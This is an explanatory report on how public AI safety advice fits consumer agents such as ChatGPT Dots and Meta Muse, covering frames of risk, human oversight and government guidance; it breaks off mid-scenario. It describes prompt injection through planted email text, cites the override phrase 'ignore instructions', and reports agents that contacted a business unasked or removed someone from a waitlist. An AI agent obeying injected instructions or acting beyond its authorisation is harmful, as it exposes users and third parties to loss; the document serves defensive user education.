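# Public AI safety advice and autonomous agents: how it frames risk, and whether it prepares people to supervise them

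## What an AI agent is and what supervising one requires

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and accounts. People use a chatbot mainly for answers or conversation, and take any action that follows themselves. The two often run on the same language model and appear in the same app, but they differ in the equipment around the model. An agent may have a web browser, a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card, plus software that keeps it running until the task ends.

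Governments, online safety regulators and charities publish advice for individuals and families on using AI safely. Much of it dates from the years when consumer AI meant chatbots, and it warns mainly of wrong answers, leaked secrets, fakes and unhealthy attachment. Every piece of advice has a frame, meaning what it presents as the danger, where the danger comes from, and which act protects the reader. For example, "Check the answer against another source" frames the danger as a false statement, the model as its source, and checking as the protection. This works well when nothing happens until the reader acts, but an agent may have already acted before the reader checks.

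### One trip, booked two ways

BSI's *Agentic AI*, a 2026 podcast episode from Germany's federal office for information security, uses a trip to Italy to explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. A chatbot answers a question about the trip, perhaps with some flights and a hotel, and the user then opens the airline's site, enters the dates, checks the price and pays. An agent told to book the whole trip compares flights, checks hotels, matches dates and, if the user has authorised it, prepares the bookings or makes them.

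Underneath is a loop. Products differ in the details, but in outline it runs like this:

1. Read. The software gives the model the user's request, a list of the available tools, and a record of everything so far.
2. Plan. The model produces a next step, for instance finding a free week in June.
3. Call a tool. The model outputs a short structured request, such as "calendar, 1 to 30 June". The surrounding software carries it out.
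4. See the result. The software adds the calendar entries to the text that the model reads.
5. Repeat. With a free week in hand, the next round searches for flights, the one after that for hotels, until the model reports the task finished or the software stops to ask the user something.

A mistake in one round of this loop can carry into later rounds. If the agent picks the wrong week in the first round, it will then search for flights and choose a hotel for that week. A chatbot can make the same error, but its user still has to type the dates into the airline's form and has a decent chance of noticing the mistake then, while the agent's user may first see the dates in a confirmation email.

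The line between the two kinds of system is increasingly blurry. Benjamin Bechtloff, the podcast's guest, who researches agents at the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, points out that the first version of ChatGPT answered straight from the model. Asking it now to find a black shirt for a weekend party sets off planning and tool use. So a fair number of people use something agent-like without having chosen to. For safety, the label matters less than which tools and accounts the system can use.

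### Where the user's position changes

A chatbot's user decides what to disclose one message at a time, whereas an agent's user grants permissions (access or authority, such as reading mail, sending messages or paying) before the work starts, and often before knowing what the work will need. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) give an example from ChatGPT Work, a part of the product that carries out tasks. When a website asks for a login, the user enters the credentials on the site's own screen, and the session may then stay open for future tasks. The model never sees the password, but this does not limit what the agent can do inside the account, and the user may have forgotten about the open session by the next task.

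People mostly write or choose the material they give a chatbot, but an agent reads web pages, files and messages that other people wrote and that the user may never look at. Since August 2026, ChatGPT users on the paid Plus and Pro plans have been able to set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so a stranger can start the agent by sending an email. The model receives both the email and the user's request as text, so it can treat a sentence planted in the email as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

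Then there is the action itself. The release notes invite users to "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". Actions that require approval pause until the user reviews them, so the user's hand has not vanished from the process. It has moved to a few points that somebody picked in advance. Bechtloff describes how this feels from the inside. While moving house he told a browser agent to find a removal firm, then went back to work. Some time later his phone rang. A removal firm wanted to know whether the enquiry was really his and whether the details were complete, and asked for photos of the flat. The agent had contacted a business in his name, and he found out from the business. (He had supplied a throwaway phone number and email address, which is more care than most people would take.)

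In the newest products, the agent can also start the task. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's Dots as "always-on agents" that each have their own computer and work across the apps the user connects, within limits the user sets. In an everyday example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that the price of a television bought a few weeks earlier has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user did not ask for any of this and first learns of the task when deciding whether to approve it.

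### How common agents are

Until recently, personal agents were a product for enthusiasts. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December the company extended Dots to the $20 plan and, for the first time, to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. A dot can browse, send email and make purchases if the user gives it the necessary access. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), 2 December also brought US subscribers on the $20 plan a wallet feature for purchases they approve, and let Dots sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total audience at 1.2 billion people a week, but that figure doesn't show how many people use Dots, because it includes people on free plans, which don't come with Dots.

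Better figures are available for Meta's rival agent, Muse, which Meta announced on 8 September 2026 in *Introducing Muse* (2026). *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told analysts more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. That is about one account for every thirty adults in the two countries, in six weeks.

The number of accounts overstates use, though. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, drawing on internal data from a few weeks after launch, reports that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. Zuckerberg said about 25% of those who had set it up, or some 2.5 million people, used it daily, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian-language report, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. He named connecting the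 agent to email and calendars as a popular use. Shopping was another. 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, a Chinese summary of the same call, reports that more than a quarter of users placed orders through Muse, averaging over $200 an order. These are company figures given to investors, but they suggest that many early users quickly granted the permissions with the most at stake.

Most US adults do not yet use AI agents. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a Channel V Media survey of 7,675 people in which 8% of US adults used agentic AI and 18% called agents a good idea. Language models are more widely used. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used one in the week before a May 2026 poll, up from 52% in early 2025. The two surveys used different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. The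 8% is also probably low by now, because Rijo's article appeared three weeks after Muse did, and people who asked ChatGPT for a black shirt may not have counted themselves as agent users.

The most detailed survey of how people behave once they can connect an AI tool to something else predates all of these products, and is best read as a baseline. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024, a sample matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They analysed answers from the 906 who used a tool such as ChatGPT at least weekly, 601 of them at work and 763 in their free time.

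| Behaviour, UK weekly users, mid-2024 | At work | Free time |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI tool access to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Loaded in content they had not created | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |

The bottom row deserves the most attention because someone else's text can then reach a system that can act on another program. Calendars and email clients were among the programs that people connected most often. In the work group, only workplace permission to use AI tools predicted whether someone had connected a program. Concern about security and self-rated skill did not. The data are all self-reported, and Grosse and Ebert caution that risky behaviour is not the same as actual harm.

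Still, the baseline is out of date in one respect. In 2024, a person had to connect a program and separately upload a stranger's file to end up in the bottom row. Connecting a mailbox to an agent does both at once, because a mailbox is full of text that other people wrote. A habit that 8% of free-time users had becomes the ordinary way of using the product.

### What effective oversight means

The user of a consumer agent is responsible for supervising what it does. Users rely on a mental model, a working picture of how the system behaves, to predict its actions and decide when to step in. A person who pictures an agent as a better search box will worry about whether its results are true, but probably won't wonder what it has sent.

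Effective oversight is supervision by someone who can see what matters, understand it, and stop or correct the agent in time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that to do this a person needs causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, and that anyone who has all four is effective.

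Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An observer lacks it, as does a person with only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is not wired to anything. An option that is costly, like halting a whole production line, still counts as real. On the trip to Italy, the user has causal power if the agent asks for approval before paying. A cancel button that appears after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket is close to a pseudo-option.

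Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Suppose the agent asks its user to approve paying a €640 fare. The user knows the price, but may not be able to tell whether the dates are right or a suitcase is included, depending on what else the screen shows.

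Self-control, in this account, means that the person can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. It requires attention as well as sobriety. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders and the oversight stops being effective. This is a problem for personal agents, because customers are paying mostly for the freedom to stop watching. A more reliable agent may well be harder to supervise, because people tend to accept the output of a system that is usually right instead of checking for themselves, which is called automation bias, and a long run without trouble can make them careless.

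Fitting intentions means wanting to supervise properly. Consumers have some incentive to do so because the money is their own, but they can also face the kind of role conflict that Sterz and colleagues discuss. For instance, a hiring manager has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfair selection by the software. Similarly, a user who wants an agent to book a trip tonight is also the only person who might delay the booking. The incentive to supervise well is even weaker when a mistake would harm someone else, such as a person who receives the agent's emails.

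All four conditions come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that threshold open, so their account cannot be used to certify a given product. On their view, moral responsibility consists of the first three conditions, so a user who could not see the problem, or could do nothing about it, was not morally responsible for the result, whatever their legal liability. People's sense of their own role seems to fit this view. In an oversight experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These are feelings rather than measured knowledge, but they hint that an approval step that offers no meaningful choice could also make the supervisor less engaged.

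Sterz and colleagues wrote this framework for high-risk systems of the kind the EU's AI Act covers, where an organisation appoints somebody to do the overseeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions to guide interface designers, also treats oversight as a job. Applying the framework to a person at home with a phone is therefore an inference. The definitions carry over fairly easily, but several of the sixteen factors that Sterz and colleagues list as helping or hindering oversight, such as training and adequate job design, presuppose an employer. At home, any training has to come from the product or from public advice. Advice can help people know what to look for before they approve a payment, but it cannot put the travel dates on the approval screen.

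## How general advice on AI describes the danger

Advice on AI frames risk by describing a harm, who or what causes it, and what the reader should do. For example, *Artificial intelligence consumer tips*, from the government of Alberta, Canada, warns that a chatbot may answer "Can I eat this mushroom?" differently from "Is this mushroom poisonous?" The harm is a wrong answer, caused by the model and partly by how the person phrased the question. The document advises readers to compare important answers with another source.

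The same questions apply to the fourteen pieces of advice in the table below. The advice comes from government bodies, Australia's online safety regulator, two non-profits and an English parish council. This is a convenience sample. Australia is heavily overrepresented, there is nothing from Asia, and two large American non-profits, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports, are missing. The fourteen are also not fully independent, since several bodies give one of the rules in almost the same words. The number that contain a given warning is therefore a poor guide to how common that warning is worldwide.

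### Four recurring frames

Nearly all of this advice falls under one of four frames: false answers, disclosure, fakes and scams, and attachment.

Most people will have met the warning that AI can give false answers. *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026), from the Australian research non-profit Gradient Institute, explains that a chatbot builds its reply one word at a time by predicting what is likely to come next, so a reply can be fluent and wrong. It advises readers to check specific claims, numbers and named sources elsewhere, and not to ask the chatbot to check itself, because it may repeat the error. For matters of opinion, the guide suggests asking "Is it worth switching to a standing desk?" and then asking whether standing desks are overhyped. A chatbot that agrees both times is mirroring the user. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) tells people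 not to take AI outputs at face value, and *Think Intelligent About Artificial Intelligence*, from the American non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance, tells them to fact-check everything.

This framing makes the reader responsible for checking the AI's answers, which can cause harm only if the reader acts on them. One of the Gradient Institute's cautionary cases is a 60-year-old American who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about removing table salt from his diet. The answer could not harm him until he changed what he ate, so a second opinion at any point before then would have come in time.

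Advice about disclosure places the danger in what the person types. *Secure Our World Using AI Tip Sheet* (2024), from the US federal cybersecurity agency CISA, gives a rule that The Elm's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month Stay Safe Online When Using AI* reprints: "if you wouldn’t post it on social media, don’t share it with AI." The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Does AI Take Your Data?* and *Security Tips*, from the Maltese government cybersecurity body NCC-MITA, give the same rule in slightly different words. *Why you should never give your personal information to AI*, from the Canadian federal campaign Get Cyber Safe, specifically warns against sharing a social insurance number.

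The Alliance explains that providers of public AI tools often keep what people enter and train future models on it, and that other users might end up seeing it. Many tools let users turn off the training, but the Alliance warns against relying on this as a failsafe. So although much of the risk comes from how the company handles data, users have to protect themselves by editing each message before sending it. North Carolina suggests describing a situation without names, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* suggests placeholders such as "ACCOUNT NUMBER".

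Fakes and scams can hurt people who never use AI, because the harm comes from someone else's use of it. Alberta tells people to watch emails for spelling mistakes and greetings like "Dear Consumer", but the Gradient Institute says these signs are no longer reliable. A May 2026 leaflet on the website of Hemington, Luddington and Thurning Parish Council agrees about spelling and suggests looking for slightly odd email addresses or incorrect logos instead. A better defence, which all three recommend, is to contact the supposed sender through details the reader already trusts or has looked up independently. The institute also suggests a family code word for phone calls, which might have helped a Florida woman who lost $15,000 to scammers who had cloned her daughter's voice.

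This frame also dominates the AI chapter of the *Online safety guide* (2026), which the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, published for parents in September. The chapter, "AI and what's real online", comes last of five topics, after gaming, social media, cyberbullying and explicit material. It covers convincing fakes, content shaped to hold attention, and chatbots, companions and toys that seem human but may give inaccurate or unsafe responses. It teaches a method called Stop, Think, Check, in which children pause before they click, share or reply, ask who made the content and what that person wants them to do, and then look for other sources or ask a trusted adult.

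The regulator teaches those steps for everything children come across online, and reassures parents that they can use the steps without understanding every new technology. This helps busy parents, because one habit covers a doctored video, a rumour and a chatbot's bad advice. But the habit only works if the child has a chance to pause.

Attachment differs from the other frames because the conversation itself is the hazard. The eSafety Commissioner's *AI chatbots and companions* covers chatbot apps that simulate friendship or romance. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued online safety advisory on risks of AI chatbots* dates the advisory to 18 February 2025, when the regulator had counted more than 100 such apps. The harms listed in the advisory include dangerous advice about drugs or self-harm, dependency and withdrawal from other people, confused ideas about consent, greater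 vulnerability to sexual grooming, and heavy spending on "exclusive" features. The cause is largely commercial, because companies often design these apps to keep people talking.

What parents should do about it looks much like advice on cutting down any habit. They are to set limits, help the child notice triggers such as loneliness and boredom, reduce use gradually, and encourage hobbies and in-person friendships. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Social AI Chatbots Consumer Alert* (2025) has parents talk to their children, monitor their usage and turn on parental controls. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions* warns that the relief a lonely child gets from AI could turn into dependency. In the eSafety Commissioner's *How AI is influencing new online risks for children and young people* (2026), a summary of a webinar for parents, the regulator extends the warning to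 AI toys. (It is not uniformly hostile to companions. The eSafety Commissioner (2025) also has an information sheet for educators, which suggests that they may let neurodiverse young people practise communication without fear of rejection.)

This is the only frame in which the reader is a supervisor, but the person they supervise is their child. Parents in Colorado are advised to watch how long their children talk to chatbots and on which platforms, which is a different skill from watching what software does with a mailbox.

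| Advice | Date | Harm | Cause | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Aug 2024 | Leaked private data | AI systems that learn from what users enter | Keep private data out; follow four basic security habits |
| eSafety Commissioner, companions | Feb 2025 | Dependency, dangerous advice, sexual content | Apps that companies build to prolong use | Talk to the child, set limits, offer alternatives |
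| Colorado Attorney General's Office | May 2025 | Harm to children from social chatbots | Chatbot services | Talk, monitor, use parental controls |
| eSafety Commissioner, webinar | Apr 2026 | Fakes, attachment, loss of privacy | AI tools and platforms that profit from attention | Question what you see, protect what you share, talk |
| Hemington, Luddington and Thurning Parish Council | May 2026 | Scams, over-reliance | Scammers with AI | Check context, details and identity |
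| North Carolina Department of Information Technology | June 2026 | False answers, leaks, fakes | AI outputs; users who share too much | Verify, leave out names, use your own judgement |
| Gradient Institute | July 2026 | False answers, leaks, over-reliance, scams | Models, AI companies, scammers | Verify, limit sharing, keep practising skills |
| eSafety Commissioner, parents' guide | Sept 2026 | Fakes, unsafe responses, manipulation | AI content and human-like tools | Stop, Think, Check |
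| Government of Alberta | Undated | False answers, leaks, scams | Models, businesses, scammers | Cross-check, share nothing sensitive, don't rush |
| Get Cyber Safe | Undated | Leaked personal data | Chatbots that receive it | Never share sensitive details |
| National Cybersecurity Alliance, data | Undated, cites a 2025 report | Leaked company and customer data | Tools that keep and reuse inputs | Enter only what you would post |
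| National Cybersecurity Alliance, basics | Undated | Leaks, false answers, AI-aided crime | Models, AI companies, criminals | Keep secrets out, fact-check, secure accounts |
| NCC-MITA | Undated | Leaked personal data | Chatbots and the access they have on a device | Share only what could be public; disable unneeded access |
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | Undated | Dependency, data collection, wrong answers | Companion bots | Watch for warning signs |

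### The case for these frames

All four frames respond to real harms, some of them very serious. When the US Federal Trade Commission was starting an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, Fortune (2025) described two lawsuits. A Florida mother had sued Character.AI, a companion service, for wrongful death after her teenage son's suicide. She said he had developed an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, alleged that ChatGPT coached him in planning and taking his own life. Courts had not established these claims, but a child-safety regulator could hardly wait for them to do so. The companies' own precautions were also weak. The eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety report shows AI companions are putting children at risk* found in March 2026 that none of four companion services had any meaningful age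 checks.

The best source here on how common the lesser harms are is *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the regulator's own researchers. It covered 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026. While 78% had used an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, only 8% had used an app marketed as a companion. Half of those who had used an assistant had done so for personal or social reasons, such as asking what to do in a situation or talking about their feelings. A warning about attachment that covered only companion apps would miss most of the children it was meant for, which is a good reason to include attachment in general advice.

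One in five of the children who had used either kind of tool, or about one in six of all children surveyed, reported a potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. The largest category was controlling behaviour, at 13%, and harmful advice was at 6%. About a third (32%) had shared personal or sensitive information, such as photos of themselves or their friends, not counting details they might have given when registering.

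The survey recruited children through their parents from a commercial online panel, so they are not a random sample, and it relied on the children's own reports. The most common kind of "control", reported by 8%, was that the tool had tried to keep the child talking. Some of those children may have been describing just a chatbot that ends every reply with a question. The survey also ended days before new Australian rules for AI services took effect. Its list of harmful interactions covers only what a tool showed or said to the child (insults, bad advice, sexual images and emotional pressure), and leaves out actions such as buying, sending or deleting something. The survey is therefore good evidence for the existing frames, but it does not show whether agents cause trouble in these families.

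Poll data from adults also gives the disclosure frame some support. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *65% Now Use AI, but Majority Remain Untrained on Risks* (2025) announced a poll of more than 6,500 people in seven countries. According to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*, 43% of workers said they put sensitive work information into AI tools, and 58% of AI users said they had received no training on the security or privacy risks.

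The legal powers of the public bodies giving the advice may explain part of the pattern. Their advice closely matches those powers, although none of them says that its powers determined its advice. The eSafety Commissioner's *From homework to heartache* sets out what the regulator can enforce against AI services. The regulator's codes and standards cover child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material and, since 9 March 2026, children's access to pornography and to material on self-harm, disordered eating, suicide and violence. Companies that fail to comply face civil penalties of up to A$54.6 million. These rules don't cover an agent that pays for the wrong hotel. Colorado's attorney general invites complaints about chatbots that break the law, and CISA, a cybersecurity agency, follows its AI tips with advice on passwords, multi-factor authentication, software updates and phishing.

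Under Alberta's Consumer Protection Act, a business can be responsible when AI that it uses misleads a customer. The Government of Alberta adds that the Act may not apply when the misleading information comes from AI that the business neither uses nor offers. For example, if a traveller's own agent misreads a hotel's cancellation terms, the Act may not apply to the hotel.

Among the Australian children who had used these tools, 91% had used them for functional tasks such as finding information. In the American surveys described earlier, far more adults used language models than agents. A public body with only one page for advice could therefore reasonably focus on chatbots. A ten-year-old is also unlikely to run an agent that has access to a bank card, although a parent reading the guide might.

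That defence was stronger a year ago. The eSafety guide came out in the same month as Muse, which gained millions of users within weeks. Unfamiliarity also can't be the whole explanation, because two of the bodies had already published definitions of agents.

### Where agents appear, and where the advice stops fitting

The eSafety Commissioner told parents in April 2026 that agentic AI systems can "plan, decide, act and adapt on behalf of a user with minimal supervision". That is a fair definition, but the two sentences about these systems name no harm or precaution. The three skills that follow are questioning what you see, keeping personal details out of prompts, uploads and conversation, and talking about what doesn't feel right. The regulator's 30-page guide, published five months later, did not mention agentic AI.

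The Gradient Institute goes a little further. It opens its guide by explaining that some AI tools perform tasks on the user's behalf, such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Google's Gemini Intelligence on Android phones. Eleven tips follow, on getting started, responsible use, over-reliance and what to believe. One mentions "agents" again when discussing features that companies switch on by default, which may read a person's messages, files, photos and browsing activity. This tip comes closest to addressing an agent's permissions, because the access it describes no longer depends on what the user types. However, it deals with the data that reaches the provider and doesn't discuss what a feature with that access might send or delete.

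One of the institute's rules of thumb shows the limits of framing the danger as false answers. Under this rule, people should ask themselves before using AI, "does accuracy matter here, and can I easily check the output?" If the answer to both is yes, AI is "probably ok". Having an agent book a non-refundable flight passes this test, because accuracy matters and the dates are easy to check in the confirmation email. But the email arrives after the agent has paid, so checking it can't prevent the loss if the dates are wrong.

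The rule against disclosing personal information fails differently because, taken literally, it forbids most personal agents. An agent cannot book a flight if the user replaces their name and card number with placeholders, and anyone who connects a mailbox shares years of private correspondence without typing any of it. People who want a personal agent will have to ignore the rule, which then gives them no guidance on questions such as which mailbox to connect or for how long.

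Stop, Think, Check has a similar gap, since the agent may open the message and follow the link itself, and it hasn't been taught to ask a trusted adult. The attachment frame relies mainly on limiting hours of use, but those hours are a poor measure of exposure to an agent that works while its owner is asleep. In all four frames, harm reaches people through what they read, type, believe or feel. The advice places a safeguard at that point, but an agent's action can cause harm without passing through it.

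The advice also readily assigns responsibility. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology holds readers responsible for every decision they make with AI's help, which makes sense when someone signs a letter that AI drafted. The Gradient Institute blames any harm on whoever used or deployed the AI, not the company that built it. Yet in its own example, where Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, the ruling went against the airline that had deployed the chatbot, not the customer who had relied on it. When the AI is an agent, it is harder to tell which decisions were the user's. If Sterz and colleagues are right about what moral responsibility requires, it is fair to hold users responsible for everything an agent does only if they are also given the means to supervise it.

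### Tips that carry over to agents

Some of the tips do work for agents. The best is the Gradient Institute's advice to beginners to start with low-consequence tasks whose results are easy to verify and "easy to undo if wrong". Someone new to an agent might have it draft replies before letting it send any, or fill a shopping basket without checking out. This limits the harm from mistakes while the user learns where the agent goes wrong. But the user has to know which actions can be undone, and that is not always obvious from the screen.

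The institute also wants a person, not the AI, to make the final decision when the stakes are high and the decision would be hard to reverse. It had medical, legal and financial advice in mind. For an agent, the same rule works almost like a setting that makes the software stop and ask before any such action.

A second useful tip appears under gaming, though it also belongs in the advice on AI. The eSafety Commissioner advises parents to avoid saving payment details, agree on spending rules and use parental controls on purchases, because a child can buy things in a game with a tap. Without a saved card, someone has to enter the details each time, which brings an adult back into the transaction. This also applies to an agent's purchases and, unlike Stop, Think, Check, it works when nobody is paying attention. However, leaving the card out of the agent's own settings achieves little if the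 agent can sign in to a shop that has the card on file.

NCC-MITA advises people to disable a chatbot's unneeded access to location, photos, microphone and contacts. This advice is meant to limit what the provider collects, but it matters more with an agent, which may be able to use access to contacts to write to them. It follows what security specialists call least privilege, the principle that a system gets only the access a task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. The Gradient Institute gives the related tip to find out which AI features are on by default and turn off the unwanted ones. The National Cybersecurity Alliance also advises people to protect an AI account with a long, unique password and multi-factor authentication. Intruders who get into a chatbot account can read old conversations, and with an agent's account they may also be able to use every service connected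 to it.

People take these precautions through settings and choices they make before the agent starts work, whereas most of the advice that fails is about staying vigilant afterwards. But readers would have to pick them out themselves, because only the tip on default features mentions agents. A parent worried about an agent that shops, for example, would have to look for the relevant advice under gaming.

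## What the public is told about agents

Some advice deals with agents by name, but much of it is written for organisations, and a person at home often cannot follow it. For example, a company can log everything its agent does, but the user of a consumer product has a log only if the provider keeps one and shows it. A useful question about each recommendation is whether an individual could carry it out, or whether it requires an organisation with IT staff or the provider that builds and runs the agent.

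The Isle of Man government's advice illustrates the problem because it has one page for everyday users and another on agents. The page for everyday users is mostly about chatbots. It covers secrets typed into prompts, unsafe answers, scams and insecure AI toys. It also lists prompt injection, and explains that hidden instructions matter most when the AI has access to files or tools, but none of its six practical steps deals with that risk. The closest is to check before clicking, downloading, paying or running a command, which assumes that the reader is the one doing these things. If something goes wrong, readers are told to stop sharing information, change their passwords and contact the bank if money is involved. The list doesn't include disconnecting the agent, which someone with a misbehaving agent would also need to do.

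The page on agents lists individuals as at risk if they have connected an assistant to their email, calendar, file storage, shopping or smart home. But most of its controls are workplace measures, such as training users, teaching staff to spot phrases like "ignore instructions", deciding who may install plugins, and planning how to respond to an incident.

A few of these controls would work at home. A person can choose read-only access, require approval before the agent sends, deletes or pays, and set a spending limit, if the product offers one, in case the agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up a bill. Keeping the user's instructions separate from the documents an agent reads, or checking what goes into its memory, requires changing the software, which a user can't do however careful they are. Readers have to work out for themselves which controls they can use.

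### Advice for individuals

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an agent booking gym classes had removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, advised individuals to restrict agents to "low-risk, non-sensitive tasks" and avoid giving them broad access or decision-making authority. It also recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what the agent does, particularly where it deals with other companies' services or other users.

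The notice gives individuals no other advice. It doesn't define "low-risk" or explain how to limit an agent's access. The directorate promised further guidance for individuals, including on using AI securely, but nearly four months later this was not easy to find. In early December 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's homepage listed four resources for individuals and families: a personal cyber security handbook, a health-check tool, a media library, and help during a cyber security incident. None has AI in its title, although the handbook may cover it.

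The Australian Signals Directorate has continued to publish on AI. Its *All advice, guidance and publications* lists a September publication on agentic AI "harnesses", the software around the model, and the homepage lists a November publication on testing agents securely. Both subjects concern people who build or deploy agents. The agency's alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* is for organisations, as its title indicates.

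Singapore's advice is much more detailed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2026) and two other government agencies issued a joint advisory on personal agents on 6 November, about two months after Meta announced Muse. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) sets out the advisory's five steps, which cover access, important actions, use of personal data, scams, and effects on other people.

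The agencies advise users to connect only the accounts that a task needs, starting with low-risk ones such as a secondary email account, and to keep banking, government and healthcare accounts disconnected. They say users should never give an agent passwords or one-time codes, and should avoid giving it credit card details. Users can also limit an agent to specific folders, and are advised to review regularly which accounts it can reach. An individual can do nearly all of this without technical skill, although folder limits are possible only if the product offers them.

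The checklist in BSI's podcast gives a shorter version of the same advice. The hosts tell listeners to share only necessary data, grant only necessary permissions, and avoid using one email address for every account. Their guest, Bechtloff, went further and bought a separate computer for his experiments. He doesn't expect listeners to do this, because a sandbox, a closed-off environment on an ordinary computer, can also keep an agent away from the rest of the machine.

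A separate mailbox is the household equivalent, and it's free. It works well for tasks like Bechtloff's, where the agent writes to strangers and collects the replies. It doesn't help someone who wants an agent to sort ten years of family email, because the agent would need access to the person's own mailbox.

The Singaporean agencies advise starting with read-only permissions where possible and requiring approval for anything significant. Lee (2026), in *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*, gives deleting or sharing files as examples. AsiaOne adds that when an agent asks for approval, users should approve the request once and not choose "always allow". Someone who picks "always allow" for a £12 phone case may also have allowed the agent to buy a £900 phone. The agencies also tell users to check the agent's activity history regularly and revoke permissions they no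 longer need.

The BSI hosts want a person to complete any booking, after checking the steps the agent took. Bechtloff says users should at least press "accept" before any transaction. He would decide how much to check an action by how serious a mistake would be, so sending an email to the wrong person matters less than wrongly booking a trip for thousands of euros. This advice is sensible and individuals can follow it, but it relies heavily on their judgement. When his own agent contacted the removal firm, the enquiry was free and involved no transaction, but it gave a stranger his contact details. Bechtloff also concedes that when an AI has worked for half a day, it is very hard to trace everything it did. The advice to check the agent's steps is therefore easiest to follow for short tasks, where an agent also saves the least time.

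Public advice gives individuals the least to do about hidden instructions. According to AsiaOne, the Singaporean agencies warn that scammers may use these instructions to make an agent buy something, transfer money or reveal personal information. The agencies tell users to watch what agents do while browsing, make sure only authorised people can give them instructions, and download agents and add-ons only from trusted sources.

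The advice on downloads is practical, but the other two measures have gaps. A user watching the screen may not see hidden text, and watching takes up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Limiting who can give instructions keeps a housemate from messaging the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading a stranger's email. BSI's podcast also explains prompt injection, but the checklist offers no specific step against it. The advice on permissions offers some indirect protection, since an agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, whoever wrote the instruction.

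The Singaporean agencies also give the recovery steps missing from the Isle of Man's advice. If an agent behaves unexpectedly, they advise users to stop it, disconnect the affected accounts, change their passwords and look for unauthorised activity. They also ask users to consider whether friends, relatives and colleagues, who did not choose the agent, would be comfortable with it reading their messages. Users are advised to say when an agent has written or sent an email.

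The British consumer organisation Which? treats agents as a consumer rights issue. *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know* (Downes, 2026) mostly discusses agents that retailers use, and ends with general tips for shopping online. None of the tips covers an agent's permissions or hidden instructions, but two are also useful when an agent does the shopping. Checking out as a guest and not saving card details with the shop leaves an agent fewer payment details to use later. Paying by credit card gives legal protection under Section 75 for items between £100 and £30,000.

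But Downes adds that nobody yet knows whether that protection, or the refund process called chargeback, covers purchases made inside an AI platform. A shopper could follow the tip and still not have the protection.

Downes also wrote that fully autonomous agents were not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. OpenAI has since brought Dots to the UK. Where the payment rules apply, they require approval even if the user hasn't switched on an approval prompt, so they are more dependable than a safety tip.

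### Advice for organisations

The Australian rule about low-risk tasks came from guidance for organisations, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote the guidance, which was published in May. They wrote that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and the August notice repeats this almost word for word for individuals.

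But organisations were also told to classify each of an agent's actions by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it can be reversed, and then choose safeguards to match. A person must approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions those are. Controls should stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. Organisations should expand an agent's access and independence in stages, and reduce them after failures. A person could apply a simple form of this method to a personal agent, but the August notice leaves it out.

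One of the agencies' scenarios shows why they worry so much about access. In outline:

1. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start.
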